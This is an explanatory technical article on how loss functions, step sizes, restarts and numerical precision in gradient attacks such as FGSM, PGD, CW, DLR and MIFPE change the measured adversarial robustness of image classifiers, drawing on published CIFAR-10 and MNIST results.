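# How attack optimization choices change measured adversarial robustness

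## What an attack measures and which choices it contains

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can change the model's answer. Researchers measure robustness with an attack, a program that searches for a change to each test image that will make the model misclassify it. The model's score is the share of images that it classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no such change. The score therefore depends on both the model and how well the program searches.

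A classifier takes an image and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 integers between 0 and 255. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5.0 for "cat", 4.1 for "dog" and less for every other class. It correctly answers "cat", with a lead of 0.9. An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of an image for which a wrong class gets the highest logit. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one for the image classifier GoogLeNet by changing each value by 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record.

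### Threat model and robust accuracy

"Slightly" needs a definition, because an attacker who may change anything always wins. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey. The rules for an attack are called a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. The paper assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights, following the rule from cryptography that a defence should not rely on its design staying secret.

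Capability is the part that carries a number. The usual limit for images is an ℓ∞ limit of ε, under which no single value may move by more than ε. At ε = 8/255 a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may move at once. Writing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the allowed set around an image $x$ is

$$S(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

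Researchers don't expect real attackers to obey this rule. Carlini and colleagues defend it by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly at every point of $S(x)$. Papers instead report accuracy under particular attacks. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Mądry and colleagues popularised the term "robust accuracy" for a model's accuracy under projected gradient descent with a fixed step, so the attack was part of the definition from early on. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

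### Why the search needs a surrogate loss

For one image with correct class $y$ and logits $z_k$, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y\right].$$

The bracket is 1 if the model errs at $x'$ and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 exactly when an adversarial example exists. The true robust accuracy is 1 minus the average of this maximum over the test set. Checking every point is infeasible because at 8/255 each of the 3,072 values in an image can take up to 17 integer levels, which gives up to $17^{3072}$ points, a number with about 3,780 digits.

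Attacks use gradients instead. A gradient lists, for each of the 3,072 values, how fast some quantity rises when that value rises. The yes-or-no error doesn't work as that quantity because it is flat almost everywhere. If a change cuts the cat's lead from 0.9 to 0.3, the error and its gradient are both zero before and after. So the attack optimizes a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that tends to rise as the model gets closer to a mistake. One common surrogate is cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Another is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. In the example, the margin loss rises from −0.9 to −0.3, so the attack has a nonzero gradient to follow.

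Maximizing a surrogate can also lead an attack to the wrong image. Suppose a model classifies two altered versions of a cat image. On the first, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. On the second, it gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.46. Cross-entropy is higher on the first image, so a search that maximized it perfectly would choose the first over the second. But the model still classifies the first image as "cat", so only the second is an adversarial example.

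### One signed step: FGSM

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ once, at the original image, and moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

This is the best possible move if the loss is linear across $S(x)$. The contributions of the pixel values then add up independently, and each is largest at the edge of its value's range. If the lead of "cat" over "dog" changes by 0.05 on average for each unit of each pixel value, a coordinated shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values changes it by 0.05 × 3,072 × 8/255, or about 4.8, which is several times what is needed to overturn a lead of 0.9. Random noise of the same size changes the lead far less, because its contributions mostly cancel.

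For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of digit images. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient can change between the centre of $S(x)$ and the corner where the FGSM step ends, and the step may go in the wrong direction.

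### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Despite its name, the attack aims to increase the loss. The listing below simplifies the general version in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019). Capitals mark the choices left to whoever runs the attack.

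```
for every test image x with correct class y
 1   repeat R times                             <- RESTARTS
 2      pick a surrogate loss L                 <- LOSS, TARGET CLASS
 3      x' = x + random change within ε
 4      repeat K times                          <- ITERATIONS
 5         g  = gradient of L at x'
 6         d  = sign(g)
 7         x' = x' + α · d                      <- STEP SIZE α
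 8         x' = nearest point to x' in S(x)
 9         if the model errs at x': keep x', stop
10   count x as robust only if the model is right
     on x and line 9 never found an error       <- AGGREGATION
```

For example, a colour value of 120 might have an allowed range of 112 to 128 and a step size α of 2/255. Line 3 starts it at a random point in that range, say 125. Line 5 computes a small positive gradient, meaning that raising the value would slightly raise the loss, and line 6 keeps only the sign. Line 7 then moves the value to 127. On the next pass the sign is still positive, so line 7 moves the value to 129 and line 8, the projection, returns it to 128. It stays there until the gradient changes sign. A value that begins at 252 is also capped at 255, because the result must remain a valid image.

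Taking the sign of the gradient moves every coordinate by the same amount. Mądry and colleagues say they use it because this makes the step size easier to choose. Gowal and colleagues treated the sign as one optimizer among several and got their most consistent results with Adam, a common optimizer that scales each coordinate's step by its recent gradients.

Line 9 determines when the search stops and which point it returns. A single error anywhere in $S(x)$ is enough to show that the model is not robust on the image, so the search can end there. Some implementations instead run all K steps and return only the last point. They can miss a success if, for example, the model errs at step 12 and recovers at step 13. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by testing every visited point for an error, regardless of the surrogate loss.

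Line 2 includes the choice of target class. An untargeted attack raises a loss that can push the image toward any wrong class. A targeted attack picks one wrong class, such as "dog", and raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit. Because line 2 is inside the restart loop, the target can change between restarts. Line 10 then takes the worst case for each example, so an image counts as non-robust if any of the R attempts succeeds.

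Most gradient attacks follow this pattern. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) broke published attacks down into much the same parts (loss, starting point, direction, optimizer, step-size schedule) and found many of the attacks nearly identical. They also ran 102 implementations in over 800 configurations, found inconsistent results between implementations of the same attack, and reported five programming errors. Their scheme includes a second family, minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of fixing ε beforehand. These attacks also yield a robust accuracy, which is the share of images whose smallest known change exceeds ε.

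### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by checking that it lies in $S(x)$ and running the model on it. A failed search does not show that no adversarial example exists, because the attack may have missed one. The images that an attack breaks are therefore a subset of the images that can be broken, so the measured robust accuracy is never below the true robust accuracy.

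Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and adversarial examples exist for 500 of those. True robust accuracy is 40%. An attack that finds 400 of the 500 gives a measured robust accuracy of 50%, and a weaker attack that finds only 200 gives 70%. The examples an attack misses always raise measured robust accuracy above its true value, and averaging over more test images does not remove this error. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) contrast this with ordinary testing, where the loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

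Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much a single trained model's measured accuracy depends on the attack. The model scored 87.3% on clean images. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the group's public CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% with an attack that tries each wrong class in turn, and its true robust accuracy may be lower still.

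When two attacks on one model give different robustness figures, the lower figure is the better estimate, provided both attacks stayed inside the threat model. Comparing two models under one attack is much less reliable, because the attack may come close to one model's true robustness and greatly overestimate the other's. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states that anyone proposing a defence must show that no attack works, since a single working attack refutes it.

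Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that this bound is usually too small to be useful unless the model is trained for it. For one MNIST model at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein (2020) report in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound from attacks of 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points.

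### Models that defeat the search and models that mostly do not

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attack find them. Athalye and colleagues describe several causes. A defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, add randomness so that a single gradient is misleading, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on such effects. Their adapted attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

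In adversarial training, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model at each training step, then updates the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. Training thus minimizes the same loss that the attack maximizes.

Under a stronger search the two kinds of model behave very differently.

| Model | Weaker search | Stronger search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
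| MNIST, penalty on large logits ("logit squeezing") | 70.6% | 5.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | Mosbach and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | Croce and Hein |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | Croce and Hein |

In the MNIST rows, the weaker search is PGD with 40 steps and one start, and the stronger one uses 200 larger steps and 10,000 restarts. In the CIFAR-10 rows, both searches use APGD, a PGD variant that sets its own step size. The weaker one maximizes cross-entropy, and the stronger one maximizes a margin-type loss that targets several wrong classes in turn. The Pang model would appear twice as robust as the Mądry model under the cross-entropy attack alone, but it has no robustness at this ε.

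Uesato and colleagues found the same split with a search that uses no analytic gradients. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it, fell from 75% to below 10%, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model stayed near 47%. Mądry and colleagues suggest that PGD does well on their models because runs from different random starts end at different points but at very similar loss values, so a single run usually gets close to the best loss.

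The two kinds are not sharply separated, and adversarial training does not automatically produce the right one. When Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM at a large ε, the networks learned to resist the narrow set of examples FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. Their PGD-trained MNIST model is far more robust, but some masking may remain. In Croce and Hein's tests, its accuracy was 90.57% under both APGD attacks and 88.56% under Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

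## Why the cross-entropy loss can stall

Cross-entropy is the usual surrogate loss for PGD, but its gradient becomes tiny when a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1. Floating-point arithmetic may then round parts of the gradient to zero. When this happens, PGD moves in a wrong direction or doesn't move at all, and the model looks more robust than it is.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

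A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an image with correct class $y$, cross-entropy is

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

PGD needs the gradient of this with respect to the input. The first term contributes $-\nabla z_y$. The logarithm contributes the gradients of all the logits, each weighted by the probability of its class. Together they give

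$$\nabla \text{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i.$$

The wrong-class probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$, so regrouping the terms gives

$$\nabla \text{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla (z_i - z_y).$$

Each $\nabla (z_i - z_y)$ points in the direction that most rapidly increases the logit of wrong class $i$ relative to that of the correct class. That direction can be useful to an attack however confident the model is, but cross-entropy multiplies it by $p_i$, and these weights sum to only $1 - p_y$. The sum is 0.4 when $p_y = 0.6$ and one millionth when $p_y = 0.999999$.

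A developer can change this confidence without changing the model's answers or its adversarial examples, for instance by multiplying every logit by 100, which keeps the logits in the same order. Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that the cross-entropy gradient at a correctly classified image nevertheless goes to zero as the multiplier grows. The attack it introduces, FAB, uses differences of logits and returns the same result at any scale. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to disrupt an attack's search on purpose by training the model normally and then dividing its logits at test time by a "temperature" far below 1.

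### An example in single precision

For example, an image might have logits (30, 10, 0), where the first class is correct. Attacks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format that stores about seven significant digits. The table compares the exact gradient coefficients with those computed in single precision and with those for the same logits divided by 10.

| | (30, 10, 0), exact | (30, 10, 0), single precision | (3, 1, 0) |
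|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-class probability | 0.999999998 | 1 | 0.844 |
| Coefficient of $\nabla z_1$ | −2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | −0.156 |
| Coefficient of $\nabla z_2$ | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.114 |
| Coefficient of $\nabla z_3$ | 9.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.042 |

The largest single-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. The correct-class probability is much closer to 1 than that, so it rounds to 1, and $1 - p_y$ becomes exactly zero. The other two coefficients stay nonzero because single precision can store positive numbers as small as about 10⁻⁴⁵.

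The gradient that remains is nonzero but wrong, because the correct class has dropped out of it. Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the three logits at rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The first logit grows fastest, so the attack should lower the pixel value. The exact gradient for this pixel is about 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ × (0.2 − 0.5), which is negative, as it should be. In single precision the −0.5 disappears, the result is positive, and the attack raises the pixel value. With the logits divided by 10, the sum is −0.156 × 0.5 + 0.114 × 0.2 + 0.042 × 0.1, or about −0.051, and the attack moves the right way again. (Dividing the logits also divides their gradients by 10, which doesn't affect the sign.)

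### Small gradients, zeros and wrong signs

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so an entry of 10⁻¹⁰ moves its pixel value as far as an entry of 10 does, and a small gradient is harmless in itself. But an entry that rounds to exactly zero leaves its pixel value unchanged. An entry whose sign flips through rounding is worse, because it moves the pixel value a full step in the wrong direction. If every entry is zero, PGD stays at its random starting point and tests the same image at every iteration.

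*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) shows that the whole gradient disappears once the gap between the two highest logits exceeds a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the exponential of minus the gap rounds to zero, and so does every wrong-class coefficient. The threshold is about 16.64 in half precision (16 bits), 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision (64 bits). The gap in the example is 20, so half precision would erase all three coefficients, single precision erases one and double precision keeps them all.

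### Two models on which cross-entropy fails

Croce and Hein tested the effect of logit scale on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss for each version, with ε = 0.031 and 1,000 test images, recording robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries equal to zero. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy, even though all four versions of the model make identical decisions.

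The divisors had to be large because this model's logits are very large. Yu and Xu plotted the gap between its top two logits and found values in the thousands, up to about 25,000. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 still leaves 1,000, while dividing it by 100 leaves 100, just under the single-precision threshold.

Tuning the step size can't help an attack whose gradient is zero. Croce and Hein also ran six versions of PGD on the original Atzmon model, with and without momentum and with step sizes from ε/10 to 2ε, and then APGD. All seven attacks used cross-entropy with five restarts, and each left the accuracy at 78.94%, compared with 81.30% on clean images. With the margin loss, one of the same PGD versions reduced it to 40.21%. Yu and Xu report that 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy left the accuracy at 79.79%, while a single FGSM step on a rescaled cross-entropy reduced it to 49.76%.

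In Croce and Hein's most extreme case, the robust accuracy of the network by Pang and colleagues fell from 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy to 0.00% under APGD with targeted DLR, a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Pang and colleagues trained the network without adversarial examples, and its clean accuracy is 93.52%. Targeting explains very little of the difference, since an untargeted DLR attack left only 0.49%. Five restarts lowered the accuracy under cross-entropy only to 85.58%. Pang and colleagues reported 31.4%, so their evaluation was better than APGD with cross-entropy but still overestimated the network's robustness.

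These accuracies show that cross-entropy was a bad choice for attacking the Pang network, but they don't show that rounding was the reason. The division test does show this for the Atzmon model. The adversarially trained version of the Pang network also has much higher accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy (57.07%) than under the targeted DLR attack (43.50%).

### Logits can also be too small

Sometimes multiplying the logits, rather than dividing them, can strengthen the attack. GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to training images near a decision boundary. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) attacked a GAIRAT model with its logits multiplied by 10. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, whereas running PGD for 200 small steps on the unscaled logits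 had barely changed it. The same multiplication weakened the attack on two other models. Measured accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61% on a model trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and from 46.79% to 68.63% on one trained with a gentler variant called friendly adversarial training.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the GAIRAT result to the scaling, which they say restores gradients. However, I would expect the scaling to make saturation worse, because multiplying the logits of a correctly classified image pushes $p_y$ closer to 1 and shrinks the total weight $1 - p_y$.

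 The more likely cause is the way cross-entropy divides its weight among the wrong classes.

With logits (0.3, 0.1, 0), the coefficients of the two wrong classes are 0.320 and 0.289, so the attack pushes almost as hard toward the third class as toward the second, which is much closer to overtaking the first. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives (3, 1, 0), and the second class then gets 2.7 times the weight of the third. At (30, 10, 0) the ratio is about 22,000. The scale therefore changes the direction of the gradient even in exact arithmetic. As the scale increases, the attack goes from spreading its weight over many classes to concentrating it on the runner-up, until rounding interferes.

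### MIFPE: a scale for each image

A single multiplier for a whole model requires a search, and the best value differs between images. Yu and Xu's loss sets it automatically. They call it MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors", and define it as

$$L_{\text{MIFPE}}(z, y) = \text{CE}\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right),$$

where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits and $T$ is about 1. After the division the gap is always $T$. The logits (30, 10, 0) and (3, 1, 0) both become (1.5, 0.5, 0), with a correct-class probability of 0.629 and coefficients of −0.371, 0.231 and 0.140. The attack recomputes Δ at every iteration but treats it as a constant when it takes the gradient. Otherwise the rescaled gap would be 1 everywhere, and the gradient would contain no information about how to close it.

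Yu and Xu compared the losses by using each in a PGD attack of 100 iterations with momentum and a shrinking step size. The last column below shows the lowest accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, obtained with combinations of attacks that use at least 4,900 iterations.

| CIFAR-10 model | CE | CW | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
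| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

The 39-point gain on the Atzmon model is exceptional. On the other 18 CIFAR-10 models that Yu and Xu attacked under an ℓ∞ limit, MIFPE lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 7.6 points relative to cross-entropy, with a median of 2.6. The median gain was 0.8 points over CW and 0.9 over DLR. These gains are modest, but MIFPE uses little compute and came within 0.6 points of the lowest known accuracy on all 18 models. On MNIST, the gain over cross-entropy was at most 0.25 points, except for 4.6 on another Atzmon model, and accuracy under MIFPE was sometimes two to four points above the lowest known.

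### Is rounding the cause on ordinary models?

Yu and Xu attribute these gains to smaller floating-point errors. That explanation is sound for the Atzmon model, but their own measurements are evidence against it for ordinary adversarially trained models. On TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, the gap between the top two logits stays below about 10, far from the single-precision threshold. They also ran PGD on that model in half, single and double precision, and its measured robustness hardly changed. Double precision cuts rounding errors by a factor of hundreds of millions, so if those errors were preventing PGD from finding adversarial examples, the double-precision attack should have found more.

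Yu and Xu conclude from this experiment that higher precision does not solve the problem. The experiment also suggests that MIFPE helps such models mainly by redistributing weight among the classes. Suppose an attack has nearly succeeded and the logits are (2.1, 2.0, 1.5), with the correct class first. Cross-entropy gives the second class only 1.6 times the weight of the third. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10, because the gap between the top two is 0.1, and the ratio becomes about 148. Nearly all of the weight on the incorrect classes then goes to the one closest to overtaking the correct class. This fits what Yu and Xu observed on TRADES images that only MIFPE could break. Under cross-entropy, the lead of the correct class fell quickly to near zero and then stayed positive, whereas under MIFPE it continued below zero.

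Another of their experiments has the same ambiguity. They limited how many logits contributed to the gradient and found that attacks using more logits were stronger, which they cite as a reason to prefer MIFPE to CW and DLR. But they excluded logits by scaling them until their exponentials rounded to zero, so the number of logits and the scale changed together.

### Deriving the scale

The choice of $T = 1$ was empirical. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived a replacement, $t^*$, which the attack recomputes at each iteration. They assume a fixed maximum rounding error and choose the scale that makes the important gradient terms as large as possible relative to it. This assumption is pessimistic because floating-point formats mostly round in proportion to a number's size. The value of $t^*$ depends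 on the kind of attack and on whether it has already succeeded at the current point.

| Attack | Current state | Scale $t^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Model still correct | Solution of the equation below |
| Untargeted | Model already wrong | $\max\{1,\ \lambda\Delta/(z_{(1)} - z_y)\}$ |
| Targeted | Target not yet on top | $\max\{1,\ \lambda\Delta/(z_{(1)} - z_t)\}$ |
| Targeted | Target on top | Solution of the equation below |

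Here $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit, $z_t$ is the target's logit and λ is the threshold for the number format, such as 103.28. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, the relevant quantity is $c(1 - p_{(1)})$, where $c = t/\Delta$ and $p_{(1)}$ is the top probability after rescaling. A small $t$ makes the first factor small, and a large $t$ makes the second factor small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

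$$t^* = \frac{\Delta B (B - 1)}{-S}, \quad B = \sum_j e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}, \quad S = \sum_j (z_j - z_{(1)})\, e^{c(z_j - z_{(1)})}.$$

Both $B$ and $S$ contain $t$, so the attack has to solve an equation for $t$. With two classes, this equation reduces to $t = 1 + e^{-t}$, which gives $t \approx 1.28$. For the logits (30, 10, 0), the solution is about 1.23, and the older choice of $t = 1$ reaches 97% of the maximum.

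In the two middle rows of the table, a larger scale always enlarges the relevant terms, so only the threshold limits the scale. A targeted attack that is still failing doesn't have the saturation problem described above. It maximizes $\log p_t$, whose derivative with respect to the target's logit, $1 - p_t$, is close to 1 while the target is unlikely.

Yu and colleagues tested the new loss, T-MIFPE, only in untargeted attacks. On 15 CIFAR-10 models under an ℓ∞ limit, it improved on MIFPE by at most 0.2 points, and on several it made no difference. It was slightly worse on both ImageNet models. They claim that T-MIFPE consistently beats GAMA-PGD, a rival attack with the same 100 iterations, but GAMA-PGD reached lower accuracies on both ImageNet models and on two of the three CIFAR-100 models. Scale is also a minor part of the problem on one CIFAR-10 model they tested, which was trained with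 MMA, a method that tries to enlarge each image's distance from the decision boundary. Cross-entropy left this model's accuracy at 47.69%, T-MIFPE at 47.05% and AutoAttack at 39.76%, so improving the scale closed 0.6 points of the 7.9-point gap between cross-entropy and AutoAttack.

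## Margin losses and combinations of losses

The margin loss compares logits directly, without the softmax, so it avoids the problem cross-entropy has with confident models. Carlini and Wagner (2016) chose it after comparing seven candidate objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer $t$. It minimizes

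$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x + \delta),$$

where $f$ should be zero or negative exactly when the model answers $t$, and $c$ sets how much $f$ counts relative to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner varied $f$ and the method of keeping pixel values valid. They tested each combination on 1,000 random MNIST instances, searching for the best $c$ in 20 rounds and running 10,000 steps of Adam in each round.

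The table shows their results for random target classes, using the method for keeping pixel values valid that they later used. $F_i$ is the probability of class $i$, $Z_i$ is its logit, and $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero.

| Objective | Success | Mean size of change |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| $f_2$: $(\max_{i \neq t} F_i - F_t)^+$ | 44% | 3.22 |
| $f_3$: smoothed $f_2$ | 44% | 3.47 |
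| $f_4$: $(0.5 - F_t)^+$ | 55% | 4.03 |
| $f_5$: logarithm of $F_t$ | 100% | 3.58 |
| $f_6$: $(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t)^+$ | 100% | 3.47 |
| $f_7$: smoothed $f_6$ | 100% | 3.53 |

The means cover only successful attacks, so the low mean for $f_2$ comes from the easier 44% of cases. The formulas for $f_2$ and $f_6$ differ only in that $f_2$ uses probabilities and $f_6$ uses logits, yet $f_6$ always succeeded and $f_2$ failed in 56% of cases.

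Carlini and Wagner explain the difference through the constant $c$. The target's logit changes almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to move the attack away from the original image is therefore far too large later, and the attack no longer keeps the change small.

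This explanation fits $f_4$. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, which they call the worst of the seven, but cross-entropy succeeded every time, and the gradient of $\log F_t$ isn't small when $F_t$ is small. The paper's formula for $f_1$ also has the wrong sign, and its formula for $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. With the obvious corrections, both become $-\log F_t$ plus a constant, so they should behave almost alike, and it is unclear why one needed changes 20% larger than the other. I think the comparison is good evidence for using logits rather than raw probabilities in this kind of attack, but weak evidence against cross-entropy.

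The new attacks also broke defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first one. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue that the defence had worked by inflating the logits. When they shrank the logits again and made two other minor changes, an older attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images.

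### The CW loss and the decision

For an untargeted attack on an image with correct class $y$, the loss becomes

$$\text{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

Ignoring ties, the margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. So if $S(x)$ contains an adversarial example, the maximum of the loss over $S(x)$ is positive, and a perfect search would find an error. Cross-entropy doesn't have this property, as the cat example in the first section showed.

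The gradient of the margin loss is $\nabla z_{\max} - \nabla z_y$, where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The weights on these two logit gradients stay at 1 and −1 regardless of the model's confidence, but the attack ignores every class except the correct one and the wrong one that currently has the highest logit.

### The DLR loss

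Croce and Hein divide the margin by a second difference of logits:

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Dividing cancels any factor common to all the logits. Because the denominator is itself a difference, adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either. The second-highest logit wouldn't work in place of the third, since the loss would then equal −1 at every correctly classified point and have no gradient. The loss consequently needs at least three classes.

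| Logits, correct class first | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| (30, 10, 0) | 10 − 30 = −20 | −20/30 = −0.67 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 1 − 3 = −2 | −2/3 = −0.67 |

Only DLR stays the same when the logits are multiplied by 10. The CW gradient is also multiplied by 10, but its signs don't change, so the rescaling has less effect on PGD than the change in the loss suggests. Croce and Hein say only that an extreme rescaling could "in principle" mask the gradient of the CW loss.

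The denominator also changes the direction of the search. With the classes numbered by their logits and the first one correct, let $r = (z_1 - z_2)/(z_1 - z_3)$. Then

$$\nabla \text{DLR} = \frac{\nabla z_2 - (1 - r)\nabla z_1 - r \nabla z_3}{z_1 - z_3}.$$

At logits (3, 1, 0), $r$ is 2/3, so the attack pushes the third class down twice as hard as the correct class. As the runner-up's logit approaches that of the correct class, $r$ falls to zero and the direction approaches that of the CW loss. Croce and Hein see the denominator as a useful bias toward points where the top two logits nearly tie and the third is lower. But lowering the third logit raises the loss without moving the input closer to misclassification, so the bias could also waste steps.

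### The three losses on 43 models

Croce and Hein tested all three losses on 43 models designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives mean robust accuracy for APGD and for the fixed-step version of PGD that performed best most often.

| Attack | CE | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

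A few extreme models strongly affect these means. Cross-entropy and DLR differ by 85 points on the Pang network, which alone accounts for about 2 of the 5.5 points between their means under APGD.

CW and DLR were nearly tied with the fixed step size, and DLR led by 0.9 points with APGD. On individual models, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Croce and Hein conclude that DLR performs comparably to CW but fails less severely. The choice of loss made little difference for models built to resist ℓ2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the change to the input.

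### When one half of the margin dominates

The CW gradient is the sum of $\nabla z_{\max}$, which raises the logit of the strongest wrong class, and $-\nabla z_y$, which lowers the logit of the correct class. If the two terms have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel changes. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can push the attack in the wrong direction.

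Their toy example has a single input value that starts at 0 and can range from −2 to 2. Suppose raising it lowers the correct logit at a rate of 2.0 and the wrong logit at a rate of 0.5. The margin, which is the wrong logit minus the correct one, then rises at a rate of 1.5, so PGD increases the input. If the correct logit then levels off, the model may still classify the input correctly at +2, even though the wrong logit would have overtaken the correct one at −2. An attack that maximized only the wrong logit would have decreased the input and succeeded.

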